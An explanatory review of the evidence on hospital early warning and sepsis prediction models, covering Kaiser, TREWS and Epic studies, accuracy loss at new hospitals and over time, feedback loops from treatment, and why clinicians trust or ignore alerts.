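Kaiser introduced the Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals, one or a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. This let Escobar and colleagues compare flagged patients at hospitals already using it with patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals not yet using it, or in earlier months. They calculated the second group's scores afterwards from stored records.

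The first group had 15,487 hospital stays and the second had 28,462. Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for severity of illness, other conditions and the trend over time, the first group's relative risk of death was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate that the programme prevented about three deaths per 1,000 ward patients. They also checked whether attention to flagged patients harmed the others, and found no increase in deaths among patients who never set off an alert.

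The study's size and its check for harm make it some of the better evidence for an early warning system. But Kaiser randomised only the order of the first three hospitals and scheduled the rest on practical grounds. It is also unclear how the programme could have saved these lives. Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients changed their instructions about resuscitation. Patients in the programme were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, but that does not explain why fewer died. The researchers say they cannot rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

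### TREWS and the problem of prompt responders

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS at five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

All of these patients had an alert, so the study cannot show what would have happened without TREWS. The two groups also differ in ways other than response speed. Clinicians may confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are typical and the treatment is obvious, and slowly when the patient has several illnesses or the ward is short of staff. Each of these factors could affect survival on its own. The bias could also make TREWS look worse than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. Adjustment can correct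 only for differences that appear in the records. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of nine deployed systems, treats the TREWS result as an association. It does not pool this result with the COMPOSER result because the TREWS study compares clinicians' responses, while the COMPOSER study compares periods before and after launch.

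The same objection applies more strongly to *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a non-randomised trial in which 2,906 ward patients set off an alert. The researchers put the 1,409 patients whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours in the "guided" group and called the others usual care. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the guided group and 2.07% of the usual care group. But a patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone had reassessed them, would count as usual care unless the analysis corrected for this. Such patients would make the guided group look safer even if the reassessments had no effect.

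### Before-and-after studies

Many hospitals compare outcomes before and after they introduce a system. The COMPOSER study in San Diego covered 705 days before the launch and 145 days after it, with 6,217 sepsis patients. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than the researchers' model predicted from the earlier period, a relative reduction of 17%. At RWJBarnabas, mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Such comparisons cannot separate the alert's effect from that of other improvements made over the same period. RWJBarnabas attributes its result to a combination of staff training, greater awareness, the alerts and the automatic calls to the response team.

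Kim, Yoo and colleagues tested whether an alert could help without extra staff. They studied 164,761 admissions to three South Korean hospitals that had no rapid response team and did not mandate a response to alerts. The model, DeepCARS, uses four vital signs and displays a warning to nurses and doctors when its score reaches 90. After adjustment, ward cardiac arrests were 21% lower and in-hospital deaths 15% lower than before the launch.

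If this is right, small hospitals could benefit from an alert without paying for a Kaiser-style team, but the evidence is weak. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, and the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, the reduction in deaths remained, but the reduction in cardiac arrests was no longer statistically significant. As at Kaiser, they could not show how care had changed. Patients reached critical care 16 hours sooner after an alert, but the difference could have been due to chance.

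*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluates Stanford's programme with a better comparison, between patients who score just below the alert threshold of 65 and those who score just above it. The two groups are almost equally sick, but only the second sets off an alert. In the study of 9,938 patients, the alert reduced the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The confidence interval is wide (0.8 to 20.1), the result applies only to patients near the threshold, and mortality did not fall.

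Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas at RWJBarnabas the intervention included making more of these calls. If an alert has brought a nurse and doctor to the bedside, they may not need to call the team, so the number of calls can fall even if patients are no better off. Deaths are therefore a safer measure for comparing programmes.

### Randomised trials

Early randomised trials were discouraging. In *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014) either sent alerts about 571 patients to a rapid response team or hid them. Intensive care admitted 17.8% of patients whose alerts were sent and 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. Stays were shorter when alerts were sent, but mortality did not change, and the trial was too small to detect a modest effect on deaths. Wong and colleagues (2024) tested a digital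 early warning system in a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites adopt the system at different times until all have it. Over 12 months, they found no change in intensive care admissions, length of stay or mortality. Kim, Yoo and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which a system with an AUROC above 0.85 did no better than usual care on an outcome that matters to patients.

Sepsis trials have been more encouraging, perhaps because antibiotics give staff a definite way to respond. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to a machine-learned flag that also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the flag group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes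 a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under standard care.

The largest recent trial, SCREEN (appraised by Critical Care Reviews), used a very simple rule. Arabi and colleagues (2025) introduced electronic sepsis alerts in random order on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals. The alert was triggered when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. This is good evidence that an alert can save lives, but we can learn little from it about whether machine learning adds anything.

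A trial of a learned model also found fewer deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a model read patients' electrocardiograms and warned doctors about those at high risk. Of 15,965 patients, 3.6% in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group died within 90 days. High-risk patients in the alert group got more intensive care, so here there is at least a plausible route from the alert to the outcome. But among these patients, cardiac deaths fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which is a surprisingly large effect. Its confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction to a 99% reduction, so the true benefit may be much smaller. (CONCERN, an early warning trial that also reported fewer deaths, comes up later with the evidence on equity.)

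Taj and colleagues found that care processes, such as the time to antibiotics, improved consistently across their nine studies, six of which were randomised. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Differences in accuracy do not explain these results well, since a three-sign rule reduced deaths while a system with an AUROC above 0.85 failed to help. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit seems to depend on who gets the alert and what they do with it at least as much as on the model. This fits Duke's experience, where nurses ignored most of the NEWS alerts, while Sepsis Watch, which alerted nurses whose job was to respond, coincided with a large improvement in sepsis care. But Sepsis Watch also used a different model for a narrower problem, and Duke measured success by treatment steps instead of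 deaths. The programmes with good results tend to have few alerts per person, someone with time to respond and a treatment that works if it starts early. These features may not be enough, since Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a dedicated team and got a null result.

The extra staff alone might also explain much of the benefit. Kaiser introduced its model together with remote nurses, round-the-clock rapid-response nurses and new protocols, and Escobar and colleagues say they cannot tell how much each contributed. More randomised evidence should come from VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial of cardiac arrest prediction at several South Korean hospitals (protocol in Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). VUNO staff are again among the researchers. To isolate the value of the prediction, though, a trial would have to give both groups the same extra nurses and only one group the model.

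## Why accuracy drops at a new hospital and over time

A hospital sets a model's threshold and plans staffing around its sensitivity and PPV, but these figures usually come from patients at the developer's hospitals or from the hospital's own past patients. The model may be much less accurate for current patients, often because of dataset shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it now receives. Epic's sepsis model is a good example because many hospitals use it and its accuracy varies widely among them.

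### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression that scores each inpatient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and other data. Epic built it with data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. They counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

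| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its PPV 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians were also treating most of the flagged sepsis patients promptly without the model's help. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

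Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic took its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. In effect, the model learned to predict that clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened.

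Epic disputed the findings. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's response that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before launch. Epic also said that their threshold would suit a rapid response team screening widely, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would then have missed more. Its AUROC would still have been 0.63. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is true, but the model raised 38 alerts for each of those patients.

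Epic's sepsis model had better evidence from MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland. Emergency patients got antibiotics sooner in the randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, which used the model's sepsis flag. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* (Siwicki), the company's director of nursing informatics credits the combination of the model with MetroHealth's team of doctors and pharmacists. A model can therefore rank patients poorly at one hospital and still be part of a useful programme at another.

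Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the first version, with a total cohort of 922,754, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, so almost all the variation between results reflects real differences in settings and methods rather than chance. Epic's unplanned readmission model came closer to the company's own figure, with a pooled AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.73.

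### Detecting sepsis that doctors are already treating

The first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the patient's score rose, and the model then warned the doctor about sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) calculated the model's performance on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays in three ways to estimate how much of its accuracy came from such clues.

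| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which measures a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Before the first of these orders, the model did no better than guessing.

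This is strong evidence that the first version mostly followed clinicians' suspicions, but it may overstate the extent. A lactate test was the first sign in nearly half the cases, and a doctor who orders one has not necessarily recognised sepsis. Early in a stay, the record also contained fewer orders and results for the model to use.

### The revised version

Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The second version combines many small decision trees. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Internal documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* recommended that each hospital train the model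 on its own data before using it. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 still ran the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own data.

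| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic | One academic | Six academic and community | One safety-net |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

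The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The second version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

The sensitivity figures overstate the share of all sepsis cases that the model catches. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The model flagged 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. False alarms also remain common. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours.

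Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of a locally trained version of a sepsis prediction model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they kept only scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, although the average PPV across thresholds rose. The model was relatively poorly calibrated, and its PPV did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

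Measured accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers count predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local training on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also near Boston. Using only the highest score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. They then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts caused later true ones to be muted.

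The hourly result is closer to what a nurse experiences, but it is much lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found when they also judged individual predictions over eight hours. Local training may explain some of the difference. The method may explain more, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same point in their stays. This removes the easy task of distinguishing newly arrived patients, who often develop sepsis, from those who have been in hospital for days.

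### How hospitals differ

**Patients.** The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The second version's AUROC was similarly lowest at the two academic centres, where more of the sepsis began after admission. Dutta and colleagues also found differences within one health system, with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments treat both sprained ankles and septic shock, which are easy to tell apart, but nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal vital signs, so the model has less to distinguish patients by.

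**Outcome definitions.** Dutta and colleagues judged the same scores against three definitions of sepsis that US hospitals use for different purposes.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Among 135,163 emergency patients who went home without being admitted, 374 had sepsis by the first definition and six by the third. A hospital whose result differs from the vendor's should therefore check whether both used the same definition of sepsis before concluding that the model has failed.

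**Testing and documentation habits.** Hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process a blood count, so the share of sepsis cases without a usable early score ranged from 10% at Emory to 30% at Michigan. The same test order can also mean different things at different hospitals. If doctors at one hospital order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, a model trained there would associate the order with sepsis. It would then raise many false alarms at a hospital that orders the test for every emergency patient. Models that rely on clinicians' actions, as the first version of Epic's model did, are especially prone to this problem.

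### Changes over time

The same kinds of difference can arise within one hospital over time. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists coding practice, laboratory equipment, patient demographics and clinical practice among the things that change. Staff could trace sudden changes, such as the new troponin test at St. Michael's and the renamed medications at Stanford, to a date, but gradual changes are harder to spot.

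Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied such changes at an emergency department in Western Australia. They trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, then tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Over those years, patients returned more often and the mix of their complaints changed considerably.

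The average AUROC was 0.875 in the test years, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data. But the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from about 1 percentage point to nearly 5. Adding up the patients' probabilities gives a forecast of how many beds the hospital will need, and the average error in that forecast grew from almost zero to 7.4 beds a day. The worst quarter was early 2022, during the state's first major covid-19 wave. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed these errors, which mattered to the staff who allocate beds.

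### When successful treatment makes the model look wrong

A model can also change the data, because clinicians act on its predictions. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, so the hospital records 20 cases of deterioration among the flagged patients instead of 40.

| | Without extra treatment | With extra treatment |
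|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is as good as before and has helped keep 20 patients from deteriorating, but in the hospital's statistics it now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on these records, the new model will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. With an alert threshold of 30%, it will stop flagging them, staff will stop giving the extra treatment, and 40 will again deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the models linked to the most successful treatments may appear the least accurate.

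A fall in calibration after launch can therefore be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or it has changed treatment only where the change made no difference to outcomes. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. The same logic applies in the example, where the predictions could have stayed correct only if the treatment had failed.

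They suggest that this effect might help explain results like Michigan's low AUROC in 2021. But Epic's reply discussed what would have happened if Michigan had used the model in real time, which suggests that clinicians there were not yet acting on the scores. If so, successful treatment prompted by the scores cannot explain the result.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a way to recover the true figures:

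true PPV = observed PPV + (share of all patients whose deterioration the model prevented) / (share of all patients flagged)

In the example, the model prevented deterioration in 2% of all patients and flagged 10%, so the true PPV is 20% + 0.02/0.10, or 40%. The method worked well in simulations, but a real hospital doesn't know how many cases it prevented. It has to estimate the effect of treatment from its records, and the estimate will be wrong if treated and untreated patients differ in ways that nobody recorded. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it cannot yet handle an early warning system that updates its scores every hour.

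### When a prediction makes itself come true

The opposite happens when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold an effective treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare patients side effects, a hospital treats only those with the longest predicted survival. Its model uses tumour growth and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

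With hypothetical numbers for 100 patients in each group, the result might look like this.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only the slow-growing group gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the AUROC has gone up because survival now differs more between the two groups. Calibration has also changed, since the model predicted 40% survival in the fast-growing group and only 20% survived. But a hospital could easily mistake this for ordinary dataset shift and update the model to predict 20%. The predictions would then match the outcomes, and the case for withholding treatment would seem stronger.

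Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in intensive care. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining, the model predicts no chance of survival for such patients. If ECMO later improves, the hospital will have no data to show that it could now save some of them.

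When doctors withhold treatment from a patient who is predicted to die, they can't learn whether the prediction was right, even if the patient would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore counts correct predictions of this kind as self-fulfilling too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop, but it leaves less data to learn from, and a hospital would have to know which outcomes were influenced.

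Sepsis models can have a milder version of this problem. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both orders can make the patient more likely to count as a case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change after the launch and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

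### Remedies and their limits

Local validation, meaning a test on the hospital's own patients, is the obvious first step. For example, it would show a hospital that the right threshold is nearer 14 than 37. But it measures the model's performance at only one point in time, and the results depend on how the hospital defines the outcome and whether it counts patients or predictions. The test is most reliable before launch, while clinicians cannot yet see the scores.

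If the model ranks patients well but gives the wrong probabilities, the hospital can recalibrate it. A common method adjusts the log-odds of each predicted probability *p*, ln(p/(1 − p)), using two numbers, *a* and *b*, estimated from local data.

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Suppose the outcome occurs in 10% of patients whom the model gives a 20% risk. Setting *b* to 1 and *a* to −0.81 turns a prediction of 20% into 10% and a prediction of 50% into 31%. Recalibration needs relatively little data. But as long as *b* is positive, it leaves patients in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUROC and would not have done so for Epic's first version at Michigan.

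Local retraining can change how the model ranks patients, but it needs many more cases. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters, which would include roughly 7,000 sepsis cases at the rate that Dutta and colleagues later observed. The system's two smallest hospitals had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. A small independent hospital could not realistically train such a model alone. It is also unclear how much local training helps. The version without local training had an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 for the adjusted versions, but none of these studies compared the two on the same patients.

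Regular retraining can deal with gradual change. In the Australian study, it reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds a day, and retraining every six months worked about as well as every three. The error still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues retrained on all past data each time, so data from after a recent change made up only a small part of what the model learned from. Their model predicted admissions. Retraining is riskier when a model guides treatment, because the new data include the effects of the model's alerts.

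To decide when to retrain, a hospital has to monitor the model. One approach is to watch the inputs. The population stability index compares the share of patients in each category, such as each presenting complaint, with the share in the training data:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, an index above 0.1 indicates a moderate shift and one above 0.25 a large shift. If the share of patients with fever doubled from 10% to 20%, the index for fever versus everything else would be only 0.08. Hospitals can calculate the index without waiting for outcomes, but it doesn't show whether a shift has affected the model's accuracy. In Western Australia, the index for presenting complaints was above 0.25 in all but one quarter, yet the AUROC stayed roughly stable.

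The other approach is to monitor the model's performance. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, includes a sample plan in which the hospital reviews calibration and AUROC every quarter and revalidates the model if the outcome's frequency shifts by more than 10% or the AUROC falls below 0.72. An AUROC trigger alone would have missed the Australian bed errors, and the harmful radiotherapy policy would look like a success by that measure. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend also recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If they follow it consistently and the predicted events become rarer, an apparent loss of accuracy may be a sign of success.

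The most reliable check is to randomise. A hospital could hide the scores for a random sample of patients and measure accuracy among them, but Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes ethically difficult once the model is part of standard care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer trials that give the model to some groups of clinicians and not others, and then compare their patients' outcomes. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

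Another option is to build a model that predicts what would happen to a patient with and without a given treatment. This would address the radiotherapy problem directly, because the model would estimate who benefits. Ideally, developers would use data from large randomised trials of the treatment. If they use ordinary hospital records, they have to assume that the records capture every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

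### Should a model work everywhere?

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, thinks people often wrongly expect these models to work equally well everywhere. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), he says that predictions based on biology should hold everywhere, but those that depend on how a hospital operates need not. He would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He thinks sepsis and mortality predictions also depend on hospital operations, because hospitals differ in how they admit, test and document patients. He says vendors can earn more by building one model and selling it many times, and journal reviewers who insist on generalisability push researchers towards models that are mediocre everywhere. He would prefer hospitals to share the method for building a model and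 train it locally.

Epic's second version is close to what Shah proposes, because Epic fixed the design and the list of inputs, and Mass General Brigham matched those inputs to its own records and trained the model. The wide variation in the first version's results also supports his proposal.

Shah's distinction between biology and operations is less convincing. His example of a model that should work everywhere is a formula for ten-year cardiovascular risk that uses only physiological inputs. But NICE Framingham, another cardiovascular model, greatly overestimated risk in British patients even though it ranked them well. Shah also plays down a drawback of local training, which is that a model fitted to one hospital's data reproduces that hospital's mistakes. If doctors there tend to miss sepsis in a certain group, a label based on their orders will miss it too. The safest conclusion is that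 every hospital should check the probabilities and the threshold on its own patients, while whether it should retrain the whole model depends on how many cases it has.

Training on records from many hospitals might reduce the need for local fitting, because the data would cover a wider range of patients and hospital practices. Kukhareva and colleagues identified 23 national networks of US health records, the largest of which, Epic Cosmos, covers more than 200 million patients. EHR vendors could use such networks to train foundation models, which learn general patterns from large numbers of records and are then adapted to particular predictions. But size alone doesn't remove the differences between hospitals' records, and Kukhareva and colleagues found that models trained on these networks still need local recalibration. Of the 34 such models they found in the literature, only four had been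 used in patient care or tested prospectively.

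## Why clinicians ignore a model or follow it too readily

A model's accuracy varies between hospitals and over time, so clinicians need to rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) divides the failures into over-reliance (following wrong advice) and under-reliance (overriding right advice). Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgment would have been better. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician acts on wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from errors of omission, where a clinician does nothing because the system gave no prompt. A nurse who stops watching a patient because the early warning system has not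 raised an alert makes an error of omission.

Following the advice is harder to define for risk scores. Duke's Sepsis Watch showed a patient's card in red when the score was above 60%, but the PPV at that threshold was only 20%, so doctors were right to dismiss most red cards after checking. A red card was a reason to check the patient more closely, and it was a mistake to either dismiss the card or start treatment without doing so.

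### Sepsis Watch and the nurses' phone calls

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how Duke's emergency department used its sepsis model. A rapid-response nurse elsewhere in the hospital watched the patients' cards on an iPad. When a card turned red, or black because the patient already met the sepsis criteria, the nurse phoned the emergency doctor in charge. Only the doctor could decide that the patient needed treatment for sepsis. Duke chose phone calls because its earlier pop-ups had caused so much alert fatigue.

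The doctors never saw the app, so their trust in the model depended on calls from nurses whom many of them didn't know. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls the nurses' work "repair" because they had to mend working relationships that the new system had disrupted. Nurses were now raising a possible diagnosis with senior doctors about patients the nurses had not seen. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the report, this reversal of the usual hierarchy caused some tension at first.

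Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. The nurses had worked out their own methods for the calls. They grouped several patients into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also read the patient's chart before calling and mentioned something from it, to show that they had done more than read out a score. This unplanned step made the calls more credible, but nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the chart, which used up part of the early warning.

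One doctor described feeling watched by the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs and being more alert to sepsis as a result. Elish and Watkins wonder whether reminders such as the staff's calls, rather than the app's alerts, explain the improvement in care that Duke's managers reported.

### Reasons for discounting a model

Doctors lose patience with alerts about things they already know. One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that about an hour after every blood culture order, a call would come from Sepsis Watch to say the patient had tested positive. The model seemed to react to the doctor's suspicion, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did. The emergency doctors believed they were good at spotting sepsis and that the tool would be more useful to trainees or to hospitals with a poor record. Duke later stopped requiring calls when the doctor had clearly treated or ruled out sepsis.

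An alert can also come too early for doctors to believe it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that doctors interviewed about TREWS wanted to confirm an alert by examining the patient. They said they might act before symptoms appeared if a clinical trial supported it, or if they had previously dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis. A Duke nurse found that doctors would decline to treat patients whose vital signs were stable, even though the purpose of the programme was to treat them before they became unstable. The period when doctors can confirm an alert but still need it may be quite short.

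Some doctors wanted to know why the Sepsis Watch model had flagged a patient, and the nurses working with it couldn't tell them. One nurse, Dina Sarro, says in *AI Can Help Patients*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

Some alerts give clinicians nothing to act on. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a trial at UC Davis Health of BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, says its alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics. Managers had told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain, but she points out that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the sensor measures. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

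Clinicians also defend their professional judgment. The doctors who used TREWS said that an alert could make them consider another diagnosis, but that they would follow their own view if they disagreed. Several feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where the clinician thought the system was wrong. In Hu and colleagues' review of neurological models, three of 15 studies reported concern about lost autonomy, and six reported that clinicians liked having their judgment confirmed, though confirmation alone doesn't change their decisions.

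Clinicians may also resist a model because they distrust the hospital's motives. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told the City Council that private hospitals were spending money on AI while their units were short-staffed. A nurse who believes a model is there to replace colleagues has a reason to resist it, however accurate it is.

The last common reason is fear of blame. When Sepsis Watch began, some doctors asked the nurses whether the calls were related to lawsuits, because they worried about malpractice claims if they didn't treat a patient who then developed sepsis. This fear could also lead a doctor to treat every flagged patient. Hu and colleagues reviewed one study in which clinicians didn't know what would happen to them if they departed from the model's advice, and another in which participants thought a decision aid would be more attractive if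 it reduced the risk of litigation.

### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

None of the 20 doctors and nurses in the TREWS interviews fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. This hardly affected their use of it. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on different patients, colleagues or department heads had recommended it, and they could question its developers and adjust its sensitivity. One doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own.

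These findings come from one community hospital where adoption was unusually high, and the researchers included people who had developed TREWS. But the Duke interviews suggest a similar pattern. The nurses, who saw every patient's card and got data on the programme's success, trusted the model more than the doctors did. Several doctors asked for feedback on cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught.

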